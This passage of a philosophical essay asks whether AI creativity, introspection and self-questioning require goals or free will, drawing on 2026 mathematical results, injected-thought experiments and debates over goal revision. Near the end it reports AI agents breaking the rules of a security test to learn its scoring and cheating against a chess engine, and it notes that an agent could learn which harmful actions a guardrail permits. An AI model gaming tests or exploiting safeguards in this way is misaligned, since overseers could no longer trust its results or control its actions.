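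He would train one network to choose the actions and judge their risks. If engineers trained the two parts separately, a clever agent might learn which harmful actions the guardrail allows. Training them together should let engineers keep the agent away from cases where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain. The July theorem doesn't cover such agents.

*AI Safety* (2026) recommends using the predictor, alongside independent checks, to supervise agents that other companies build. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the predictor would forecast the consequences, and the other checks would not depend on that forecast being right.

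The predictor is easy to turn into an agent, which is a problem for safety but also supports the stronger claim. If a short program that queries the predictor and picks the best answer is enough to give the system a goal, then most of the understanding was there before the goal. So far the argument rests on a proposed design, because no one has built a Scientist AI that understands the world as well as the agents it is supposed to supervise.

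## Whether insight needs an agent

Creative work involves choosing a problem, producing candidate ideas, and judging them. In the chessboard puzzle, the person who set it chose the problem, the idea was to count colours, and judging it meant checking that 32 doesn't equal 30. An agent might be necessary for all three jobs or only some. Scientist AI's designers, for example, think a system without goals can judge ideas, but accept that producing them may require some agency.

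Producing ideas looks like the job people control most in their own minds. There is a fair amount of evidence that they don't.

### How insights arrive

In *Science and Method* (1908), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré described how he had made some of his best-known discoveries. He had spent a fortnight trying to prove that a certain kind of function couldn't exist. One evening he drank black coffee, couldn't sleep, and felt ideas colliding until pairs locked together. By morning he had shown that such functions did exist. Some time later he went on a geological excursion and stopped thinking about mathematics. As he put his foot on the step of a bus, it came to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He carried on with his conversation and checked the idea when he got home.

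Memoirs like this are weak evidence. Poincaré was writing more than 25 years later, and nobody records the bus journeys on which nothing occurred to them. Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe did a proper experiment in *Intuition in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (1987). While volunteers worked on problems, they repeatedly rated how "warm" they felt, meaning how close to a solution. Some of the problems were ordinary algebra. Others needed an insight, such as this one: water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, so when do they cover half of it? (On day 59.)

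In algebra, people's warmth rose gradually as they approached the answer. On the insight problems, it mostly stayed low until just before they found the answer. Before they started, people could also predict which algebra problems they would solve, but not which insight problems. In an earlier study, Metcalfe had found that answers to insight problems were more likely to be wrong when warmth had risen steadily.

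These ratings only measure what people notice, and a solution may take shape gradually outside awareness. Kenneth Bowers and colleagues (1990) showed people two sets of three words, only one of which had a common link. For example, "cheese" links "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". People who couldn't find the link still did better than chance at guessing which set had one. So people may notice a solution suddenly even when the thinking behind it was gradual. Either way, solvers aren't steering towards the answer, because they don't know how close they are to it.

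### Whether we do our own thinking

In *Mental Ballistics or the Involuntariness of Spontaneity* (2003), the philosopher Galen Strawson draws the much broader conclusion that most thinking happens to us. Suppose someone asks you to name an African river. You can turn your attention to the question, but you can't decide to think of the Niger, because you would have to have thought of it already. The same applies to any new idea. For Strawson, mental action is little more than setting the mind to a problem, dragging it back when it wanders, and waiting to see what comes.

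The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger reached a similar view in *The Myth of Cognitive Agency* (2013), drawing on research on mind-wandering. In one study, Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert contacted 2,250 adults at random moments through their phones and found their minds wandering 47 per cent of the time. Metzinger thinks people control a train of thought only if they could stop it, and somebody lost in a daydream can't stop it because they haven't noticed it. Including dreams, he estimates that we lack this control for about two-thirds of our conscious lives.

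An agent can do a lot to bring about a new idea, even though Strawson is right that nobody can choose one before having it. Similarly, people who go fishing can't decide which fish will bite, but they can greatly affect the catch by choosing which lake to visit, what bait to use and whether to stay past dark. The philosopher Alfred Mele makes a similar distinction about memory. Remembering a forgotten name may not be an action, but running through the alphabet to recall it is.

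Poincaré thought that unconscious work was fruitful only if conscious work came before and after it. He also warned that the feeling of certainty that comes with inspiration had sometimes misled him, so it was important to check the idea afterwards. Metzinger's estimate is an average over whole lives, and someone who has spent a fortnight on one problem is presumably in control for more of that time than someone waiting in a queue.

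Berys Gaut, a philosopher of art, includes agency in his definition of creativity. In *The Philosophy of Creativity* (2010), he holds that a creative act requires a relevant purpose, some understanding, judgement, and an ability to evaluate the work in hand. We would not call the wind creative if it blew over some paint pots and left a beautiful picture on the floor, even though the picture would be new and valuable.

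This seems right as an account of how we use the word, but it leaves open whether a thing without purposes could come up with ideas we would call creative if a person had them. A proof is just as useful whatever produced it. Gaut's conditions also don't require creators to choose their own purpose, and a painter who accepts a portrait commission can meet them all.

### Blind variation

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that new ideas arise much as new forms do in evolution. The mind produces many candidates without reliably foreseeing their value, then keeps the few that turn out well. Campbell called this blind variation and selective retention, and Dean Simonton later developed it into a detailed theory. Variation can be blind without being random. For example, a chess player may consider only sensible moves and still not know which will work.

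Kilov uses the theory to explain how experts with such brittle skills ever discover anything, and cites two findings in its favour. One is the equal-odds rule, that each thing a person produces has about the same chance of success, so people who produce more have more successes. If each of a scientist's papers had a 2 per cent chance of being a hit, the chance of at least one hit would be 64 per cent with 50 papers and 87 per cent with 100. The other finding, from Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016), is that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. If people learned to foresee which ideas would succeed, their best work should tend to come late.

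Sinatra and colleagues model a paper's impact as luck multiplied by a factor particular to the scientist. They also found that this factor stays much the same throughout a career, which fits less well with the idea that the process is blind. Chance seems to decide which of a scientist's papers will be the best, but not how good that scientist's papers usually are. Scientists have also thrown away most of their ideas by the time they publish, so we can learn little from the data about how blind the process is inside anyone's head.

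The search for ideas can't be very blind in a subject like mathematics. If a proof had 100 steps and only ten options at each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Something has to favour the promising ones early. The question is whether this must be an agent or could be a trained sense of what tends to work.

### AlphaGo's insight

AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game was so odd that commentators wondered if it was a mistake. AlphaGo calculated the chance that a human player would choose it at about one in 10,000.

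AlphaGo's way of trying out different moves was strongly guided, though it could look blind. One neural network suggested moves, another estimated the chance of winning from each position, and a search procedure explored possible continuations, returning more often to those that were going well. The first network gave Move 37 a low probability, but the search then rated it as a good move.

In *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Marta Halina judges AlphaGo by the standards psychologists apply to animals. When a crow solves a new puzzle without fumbling, it may have tried out the possible actions in its head. Halina argues that AlphaGo's search does the same with moves, which gives it an important part of creative problem solving. It lacks another part, generality, because it can't apply what it learned from Go to anything else.

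That verdict seems fair, except that AlphaGo found a better move under the description of the game it already had, whereas the person who solves the chessboard puzzle redescribes the board by its colours. AlphaGo's insight was also goal-directed, since its whole search served the aim of winning. It did not choose that aim, but it still surprised the best players in the world.

### "Aha" moments in reasoning models

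Language models that work through a problem in writing sometimes appear to change their approach partway through. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an example in which its model R1-Zero stopped in the middle of some algebra, wrote that this was an "aha moment" and started again. The words alone are little evidence of insight, because the model was trained on text by people who use such phrases.

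*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined more than a million written chains of reasoning to find out whether changes of strategy helped. These changes were rare, didn't become more frequent with training, and seldom made the answer more accurate. However, prompting a model to reconsider when it was very uncertain improved its accuracy. So most apparent insights in these models were probably symptoms of uncertainty.

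The models were far weaker than those of late 2026, and written reasoning is an incomplete record of what happens inside a network. For newer models, it is more informative to look at the results and ask whether they used an approach that people had missed.

### Three mathematical results of 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of dots can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of dots are placed on a flat surface. Mathematicians came to believe that square grids were essentially the best arrangement. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found an infinite family of better arrangements. It was a general reasoning model that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem in particular. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the argument used ideas from a distant field, and human mathematicians improved on the result within weeks.

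On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 more open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average computation was equivalent to three hours of thinking by the best version of ChatGPT. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

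One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had posed. Imagine a room full of clocks and a pile of notes, each of the form "clock 7 is five hours ahead of clock 2". If all the notes can be true together, setting the clocks is easy: start with any one and follow the notes to the others. If 1 per cent of the notes are wrong, following them soon leads to contradictions. The conjecture implies that, for clocks with enough hours on the dial, no fast method can reliably tell a pile in which 99 per cent of the notes can hold from one in which only 1 per cent can. (This assumes, as nearly everyone does, that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no fast solution.)

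Attempts to prove it usually rely on a code, a way of writing down a value with so much repetition that a few spot checks will expose a fake. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she said that the model had invented a strange recursive construction and a completely new code, which she called "some alien craziness". She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

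Another of the October results concerns whether any algorithm can tell which equations built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication have solutions in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The obvious way to extend that result to fractions was to find a formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody had found one. The model's proof doesn't need such a formula. Of these examples, this is the closest to the chessboard puzzle, because the solution came from dropping a step that had seemed necessary.

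### The invariant subspace problem

If you spin a globe, every point on its axis stays on the axis. Similarly, in any finite number of dimensions, every linear transformation maps at least one line into itself, as long as we allow complex numbers. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space.

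The answer is no. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found a counterexample for the invariant subspace problem on 14 November 2026, with a five-page proof. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and helped improve the writing.

We know more than usual about where the idea came from. On 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction from one of OpenAI's October results. That result had an easier target, a transformation T for which no part of the space is kept by every transformation that commutes with T. (Two transformations commute if their order makes no difference.) OpenAI's model had built T out of blocks, separated by projections that commute with T. A projection, P, works like a shadow on a floor, and leaves anything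 already on the floor where it is. If x is on the floor, then

$$Tx=T(Px)=P(Tx)$$

so Tx is on the floor too. The floor is therefore exactly the kind of part that a counterexample to the harder problem must not have. OpenAI's method could not solve that problem as it stood, however cleverly anyone arranged the blocks. Claude instead linked copies of the same block through small disturbances, and the final transformation is the limit of a sequence built on larger and larger finite spaces.

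So the new idea replaced one part of somebody else's construction. This wasn't trivial, since people had worked on the problem for decades and two mathematicians had announced a positive answer in 2013 before withdrawing it. Much human originality is of this kind. Leech and colleagues note that one of OpenAI's most striking October papers, on the zeros that govern the spacing of prime numbers, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

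### Choosing the problem and judging the answer

People posed all of these problems. Human researchers don't choose freely either. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone after hearing rumours of the AI proof. But someone had decided long before then that the question was worth asking.

The choice of problem can matter a lot. In the mid-1960s Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi gave art students a table of objects and asked them to arrange some and draw them. The students who handled more objects and took longer to decide what to draw produced drawings that experts rated as more original. They also tended to have more successful careers.

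It is less clear that choosing well requires goals. Leech and colleagues mention an AI-ranked list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. A system could produce such a ranking by predicting which problems mathematicians would find important, without caring about any of them. Inventing a question as fruitful as Khot's is much harder than ranking existing ones, and in none of the results above did a machine do that. But if a question is just another kind of idea, a system might produce many questions and keep those it predicts would have the most consequences.

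Part of the judging is already mechanical. Lean, the program that checks formal proofs, accepts a step if it follows and rejects it otherwise, with no preference about whether the theorem is true. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) ran the formal proof through three independent checkers, and all of them accepted it. The audit also compared the formal statement with the original question, because a checker can only confirm that a statement has been proved, not that it is the one people meant.

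Lean can't determine whether a proof is illuminating. Moshkovitz was confident that her conjecture was true long before the machine proved it, and wanted to know why it was true. On the day after the October release, according to Aaronson, almost no human had understood any of the proofs. Judging whether an idea explains something requires a standard that no one has written as a program. That suggests the standard is complicated, but gives no reason yet to think that only something with a will could apply it.

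### Novelty without goals

These results are hard to reconcile with Deutsch's view that a creative thinker must choose its own aims. The systems worked on assigned problems and found ideas that experts in those fields had missed. A defender of Deutsch could still point to choices the systems made while working, such as Claude's use of OpenAI's construction. Freedom to choose intermediate steps may well be necessary, but it is much weaker than the freedom to give up mathematics.

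They don't show that new ideas can come from something with no goals. Conover (2026), in *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, reports that OpenAI put thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. An agent working towards a proof has a goal in the ordinary sense. Companies also train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, and the models might never have found these ideas without that training.

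In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared language models before and after training with rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems in total.

An invented example shows how this can happen. The first two rows give each model's chance of solving each problem in one attempt, and the last row gives its average chance over both problems with 256 attempts at each.

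| | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 2% | 30% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average, 256 attempts each | 96% | 50% |

In the example, the rewards made the model much better at finding one solution, but it no longer found the other. If real training works like this, a model that had only learned to predict text could already produce most of the ideas, and the rewards changed how often it did. We would expect this if ideas arise by blind variation.

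The evidence has limits. The problems in the study had known answers. *ProRL* (2025), a later paper from Nvidia researchers, found that longer reward training let a model solve some problems that the original model failed however many attempts it had. A model that predicts human text has also learned from people with goals, so those goals may have shaped the ideas it produces.

A better experiment would use a capable model trained only to predict. The model would generate a very large number of proof attempts for recently solved problems absent from its training data, and Lean would discard the invalid ones. Neither the model nor Lean would have a goal. If they found the new code for the Unique Games Conjecture, or something as original, then neither producing ideas nor checking them would require an agent. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the number of attempts might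 have been too small.

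## Whether self-questioning amounts to free will

Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can reject a proof but can't wonder whether it has made a mistake or whether proofs are worth checking. People can question themselves in this way, and several philosophers have thought that free will consists in something like this ability. But self-questioning covers three abilities: checking one's own work, reporting one's own mental states, and revising one's own aims. AI systems already have the first two to some extent, so we can examine what those require before turning to the third.

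### Checking one's own work

Psychologists call the monitoring and control of one's own thinking "metacognition". The French philosopher Joëlle Proust argued in *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013) that a simpler kind of metacognition doesn't involve thoughts about thoughts. If somebody asks you for the capital of Mongolia, you often feel that you know it, or that you don't, before any name comes to mind. The feeling depends on cues such as how quickly you recall related facts. You can use it to decide whether to keep trying without any theory of memory.

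Some animals may have this simpler kind. In a 2001 experiment by Robert Hampton, rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, could either take a memory test for a peanut or skip it for a pellet they liked less. They did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they couldn't skip, as if they could tell when they had forgotten. Sceptics such as the philosopher Peter Carruthers look for simpler explanations. Perhaps a faint memory makes the test less attractive without the monkey registering that the memory is faint.

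For AI systems, the usual starting point is calibration. A well-calibrated system is right 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites earlier findings that large models' probabilities are reasonably well calibrated when questions are in the right format.

Many models have nevertheless answered when they should have admitted ignorance. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on short factual questions:

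| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

If only right answers count, o4-mini wins. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests work this way and therefore reward bluffing. They suggested telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and giving it 1 point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right can then expect a score of

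$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points, so a model that is 70 per cent sure would lose 0.2 points on average by answering.

Both models are old now, but the rule separates two parts of checking one's work. A system without goals could estimate the probability p. The threshold t reflects how much mistakes matter, and here the examiner sets it. Someone has to care about getting the sum right, but it doesn't have to be the checker.

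The estimate can be shallow. Lindsey mentions a study of a Claude model in which the mechanism for detecting whether a name was familiar worked separately from the mechanisms that retrieved facts about it. Such a model can estimate whether it has information without retrieving it, much as you can tell whether you know the capital of Mongolia before you recall its name.

### Injected thoughts

Reports of mental states are harder to test, because a language model can write a convincing report whether or not it is true. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested such reports by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its report changed too.

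While a network processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations when Claude was about to talk about bread, say, and subtracted the average for other words. The difference roughly represents the concept of bread. Lindsey then added it to the activations during an unrelated conversation:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(a_{\text{bread}}-a_{\text{other}})$$

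Here h is the model's activations without the injection, and α is the strength of the injection. The model was told in the prompt that a researcher might inject a "thought", and was asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, though a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent could still produce that result. Injections didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

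The model still usually failed. In one trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 trials suggested any introspection.

Lindsey has four criteria for introspection. The report must be accurate, depend on the state it describes, and not rely on the model's earlier output. The model must also have registered the state internally as its own before describing it. Suppose researchers inject "love" into a model and ask what it is thinking about. It may answer "love" only because the injection made that word likely. Asking whether there is an injected thought is a better test, since the injection doesn't directly make "yes" likely. Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

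### What the models detect

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large models with publicly available weights, using 821 concepts. The better of the two, a Qwen model, reported an injection in up to 54 per cent of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14 per cent. "Apple" made up three-quarters of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses.

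If the model could identify what the researchers had injected, its wrong answers should at least have been related to the right one. It seems instead to have detected something odd and then guessed what it was. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supports this conclusion with evidence from inside another model, which used largely separate mechanisms to detect an injection and to name it.

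Even a report that "something is odd" may reflect the model's own state less than it seems to. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials with no injection, in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's result often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

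Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out introspection. Someone can be right that they feel dizzy without knowing whether a drug or a fairground ride caused it. But the models' answers could also come from a very simple mechanism. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number got too large would detect many injections, and nobody would say it was examining its own mind.

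In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's processing of one sentence in a list of nine, then asked the model which sentence it was. They also trained a simple classifier to answer the same question from the model's activations. They found that some of the information needed to answer is very easy to extract.

| Stage of the model's training | Classifier | Model's own answer |
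|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time. The classifier was right 37 per cent of the time even when the network was untrained, with random settings, so the alteration leaves an obvious trace. The model's success also depended heavily on which layer the researchers altered, and fell to 38 per cent at a later one.

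This result matters for the question of will because a base model, which has learned only to predict text, could report a fact about its own processing before being trained as an assistant. Detecting *whether* something has been injected seems to require more training. Lindsey found that base models couldn't do it, and Macar and colleagues traced the ability to a later stage of training that contrasts better answers with worse ones. That stage teaches a model which answers people prefer, and it produced the ability with examples from any of the subjects they tried, so there is little reason to think that the model had to acquire aims first.

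Training can also hide a model's ability to detect injections. When Macar and colleagues removed the part of a model's activations most closely associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a model a document arguing that AI introspection was possible. The model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with hardly any more false alarms.

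Other states seem not to affect what models report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and remained detectable where the model formed its answer. Without training, the model reported pain at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in control trials, though the researchers could train it to name the state without error.

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran many of these experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller thinks other explanations generally undermine the case for introspection, but adds that outsiders can't directly test the leading companies' models, which are the most plausible candidates for it. The published results for Claude come from models more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

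### Reporting why one chose

Sam Altman's imagined test for GPT-8 included asking the model why it had chosen to work on quantum gravity. Experiments with injected thoughts are a poor guide to whether we could trust its answer, because a model does not choose the thoughts injected into it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied something closer to a motive.

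Researchers trained a model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. They generated each character's preferences at random, for instance about noise and price, and told the model only which option was correct each time. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how much weight each feature carried, which they had never trained it to say.

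| | Correlation of choices with the hidden preferences | Correlation of reports with the model's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

So the model could act on preferences well before it could describe them. Atkinson and colleagues then examined the internals of pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they described their choices. In the more accurate models, the parts that mattered for choosing and for reporting overlapped more (a similarity of 0.34, against 0.08). This suggests that engineers could someday check a model's account of its motives independently. However, the test covered simple preferences of invented characters, and several smaller models never learned to report them.

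The wider evidence is mixed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, so it seemed to have some inside information. In another, models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. Some apparent successes need no inside information. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that correctly reported how much randomness its settings allowed, apparently from the style of the text it had just written, which anyone could have read.

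People aren't reliable at explaining their own choices. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair furthest to the right and 12 per cent the pair furthest to the left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. If free will required accurate knowledge of why we choose, people would have much less of it than they suppose.

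### Wanting to want something else

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of free will as a kind of self-questioning in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want one, which is a desire about a desire. Frankfurt uses "will" for whichever desire moves someone to act, and thinks that people have free will when they can have the will they want.

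Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. One hates the addiction and wants to act on the desire to stay clean, but acts on the desire for the drug instead, so this addict's will is not free. The other may feel the same conflict but doesn't care which desire leads to action. Frankfurt calls the second addict a wanton, and puts all non-human animals and very young children in the same class.

Frankfurt says that a wanton, a being with no preference about what to want, could still reason very well about how to get what it wants. His account therefore allows for brilliant minds without free will. AlphaZero always plays to win and has no view about whether winning is worth wanting, so it would be a wanton if it had desires at all.

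In 1975 Gary Watson asked why a desire about desires should have any special authority, since it is only another desire and the addict might not care whether it prevails. The same problem arises with machines. Engineers could give a program something like desires about its desires by adding a rule that lowers the weight of any goal on a forbidden list, but whoever wrote the list would have done the questioning.

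### Reflection as something we do

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that a self-conscious mind can step back from any impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. Having the impulse doesn't answer that question, so the person has to decide. On this view, reflection is already an exercise of agency.

Even if we learned that determinism was true, we would still have to decide what to do. Korsgaard imagines knowing that a device in your brain will control everything you do today. You can't just sit back and wait for it to act, because you would have to decide to sit back. This is a good argument that people must treat themselves as free when they deliberate, but they could be mistaken about being free.

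Richard Moran makes a related point about self-knowledge in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). If someone asks whether you think it will rain, you look at the sky rather than examine your own mind. If someone asks whether you intend to go to a party and you haven't decided, you answer by deciding. In both cases you learn what you think or intend by making up your mind. But a patient who accepts a therapist's evidence that they resent their brother, yet sees no reason to resent him, knows about the resentment only as an outsider would.

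Given Moran's distinction, the injection experiments could have shown little about will even if the models had passed every time. They test whether a model can notice a state it has no reason to be in, which puts it closer to the patient's position. Atkinson and colleagues' experiment is nearer to what Moran has in mind, because the choice and the report partly shared a source.

Moran and Korsgaard's accounts fit decisions better than the other two kinds of self-questioning. We don't decide whether we have a headache, and a pupil who adds up a column of numbers again isn't deciding what to value. Even when we make a decision, we can do so without questioning our aims. Someone choosing between two trains has to reflect, but may never doubt that they want to get home.

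### Whether a mind would question its last aim

The orthogonality thesis is that almost any intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to combining this thesis with the fear that a superintelligent machine would take over the world. They accept that a machine that only found good ways to reach a given goal could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. But they argue that taking over the world would need a wider intelligence, and that a machine with this wider intelligence could also question its goal.

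They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo. To be dangerous, it would have to work out that it can't win at Go if somebody switches it off, and that controlling the world would help it win. Since this already requires thinking beyond the board, they ask why it should stop before reaching the thought that some things matter more than winning at Go. People do have such thoughts, and sometimes act on them.

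Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could have the thought but would judge it by the goal it already had. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considers caring about ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Keeping its current goal will nearly always produce more, so it does not change.

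Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and promise 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first machine would then rewrite its goal for the sake of paperclips. This is the clearest case in which such a machine changes its deepest aim, but it is blackmail, which most people would consider the opposite of a free choice.

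The reply is convincing for a machine with one precise and permanent goal. But the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine couldn't recognise that, by some deeper standard, ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its only goal. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

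He also says that Müller and Cannon would be right about every superintelligent machine only if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover them, and knowing them would move it to act. Philosophers dispute all three conditions.

A mind with many aims can change them in a less demanding way, by judging each against the others. It could eventually replace them all, like the club whose committee gradually replaces all its members. Häggström doubts whether people have final goals at all, and sees their flexibility as partly a symptom of confusion. Even so, that flexibility lets them revise their aims without any ultimate standard. Whether an AI could do the same depends on how its goals are built, which intelligence alone doesn't determine. So Müller and Cannon are right that a general intelligence could think about its goals, but they haven't shown that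 it would change them.

### Four accounts of free will

Whether self-questioning amounts to free will depends on which account of free will one accepts. The table lists four, including Frankfurt's and the libertarian account, which holds that prior causes must not determine a free choice.

The third is reasons-responsiveness, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed as an account of the control that moral responsibility requires. On this account, a person has that control if the process behind their action would have responded to good reasons for doing something else. The chemist's decision to drop the battery project and study the odd failures was responsive to reasons if the chemist would have gone back to the additives on learning that a broken thermometer had caused the failures. A compulsive thief who would steal even with a police officer watching lacks this control.

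The fourth is Christian List's functional account, which requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. List doesn't think determinism rules out alternatives. A full description of every particle in the chemist's brain might allow only one future, but a description of the chemist's beliefs and desires leaves out most of that detail and could be compatible with either decision. For List, the options that matter are those at the level of beliefs and desires.

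| | Checking one's work | Reporting one's states | Revising one's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | Not free will | Not free will | Free will only if prior causes left the revision open |
| Frankfurt | Not free will, since it needs no desires about desires | Not free will, since a wanton could describe its desires | Free will, if the agent can make its will what it wants it to be |
| Reasons-responsiveness | A small part of it, if finding a mistake changes what the agent does | Not needed | Free will, if better reasons would have led to a different revision |
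| List | Can improve control, but isn't enough | Not needed | An exercise of free will if all three conditions hold, but not required for it |

Frankfurt defines free will as the power to revise one's aims in light of what one wants to want. Under that definition, a mind that can question its aims in this way must have free will, but this is true by definition, so we learn nothing new about minds from it. Accounts that define free will as responsiveness to reasons come close to the same result.

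On the libertarian account, self-questioning and free will can each exist without the other. A deterministic program might rethink every aim it had, for excellent reasons, and still not be free. A person who could never stop wanting pleasure might still make an undetermined choice between two cakes, and that choice could be free. So a libertarian could not establish whether a machine was free by examining its ability to question itself.

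### Whether AI agents already have free will

Frank Martela's *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), which also draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, argues that agents combining a language model with memory, planning and the means to act already meet List's conditions. Its two test cases are Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary military drone.

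Voyager sets itself tasks such as making a better pickaxe, writes code to carry them out, and tries again if the code fails. It could have chosen other tasks, and its plans affect what it does. According to The Debrief, Martela concludes that "we need to assume they have free will" to understand such agents and predict their behaviour.

That argument may be too broad. Kasparov could only play against Deep Blue by assuming that it wanted to win and would choose between the available moves, so if needing that assumption is enough for free will, Deep Blue had it too. Martela could accept this and say that free will comes in degrees, but the term would then mean much less than most people mean by it. How useful the assumption is may also depend on who is making the prediction, because an engineer with good enough tools for looking inside the system might not need it.

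Another objection is that Voyager's freedom covers only the steps. Its designers' instructions told it to discover as many different things as possible, and it chose its tasks with that in mind. List's conditions allow this, so the objection doesn't refute Martela's claim. It does mean that the claim gives little support to the idea that intelligent machines will come to choose their own aims. (Spitenik gives less still, since it doesn't exist.)

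Some philosophers would reject the first condition, that these systems are agents. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, wants AI researchers to call something an "agent" only if things can be "up to" it. It makes sense to say that it was up to the chemist whether to drop the project. It is less clear whether anything is up to Voyager or whether we are just describing its program in familiar words.

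More recent agents have gone well beyond their instructions. In August 2026 the AI evaluation group METR published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken the rules during a security test. It seems they did so mainly to learn how the test was scored. Like the agents that cheated against Stockfish, they were apparently still working on somebody else's task rather than revising their aims.

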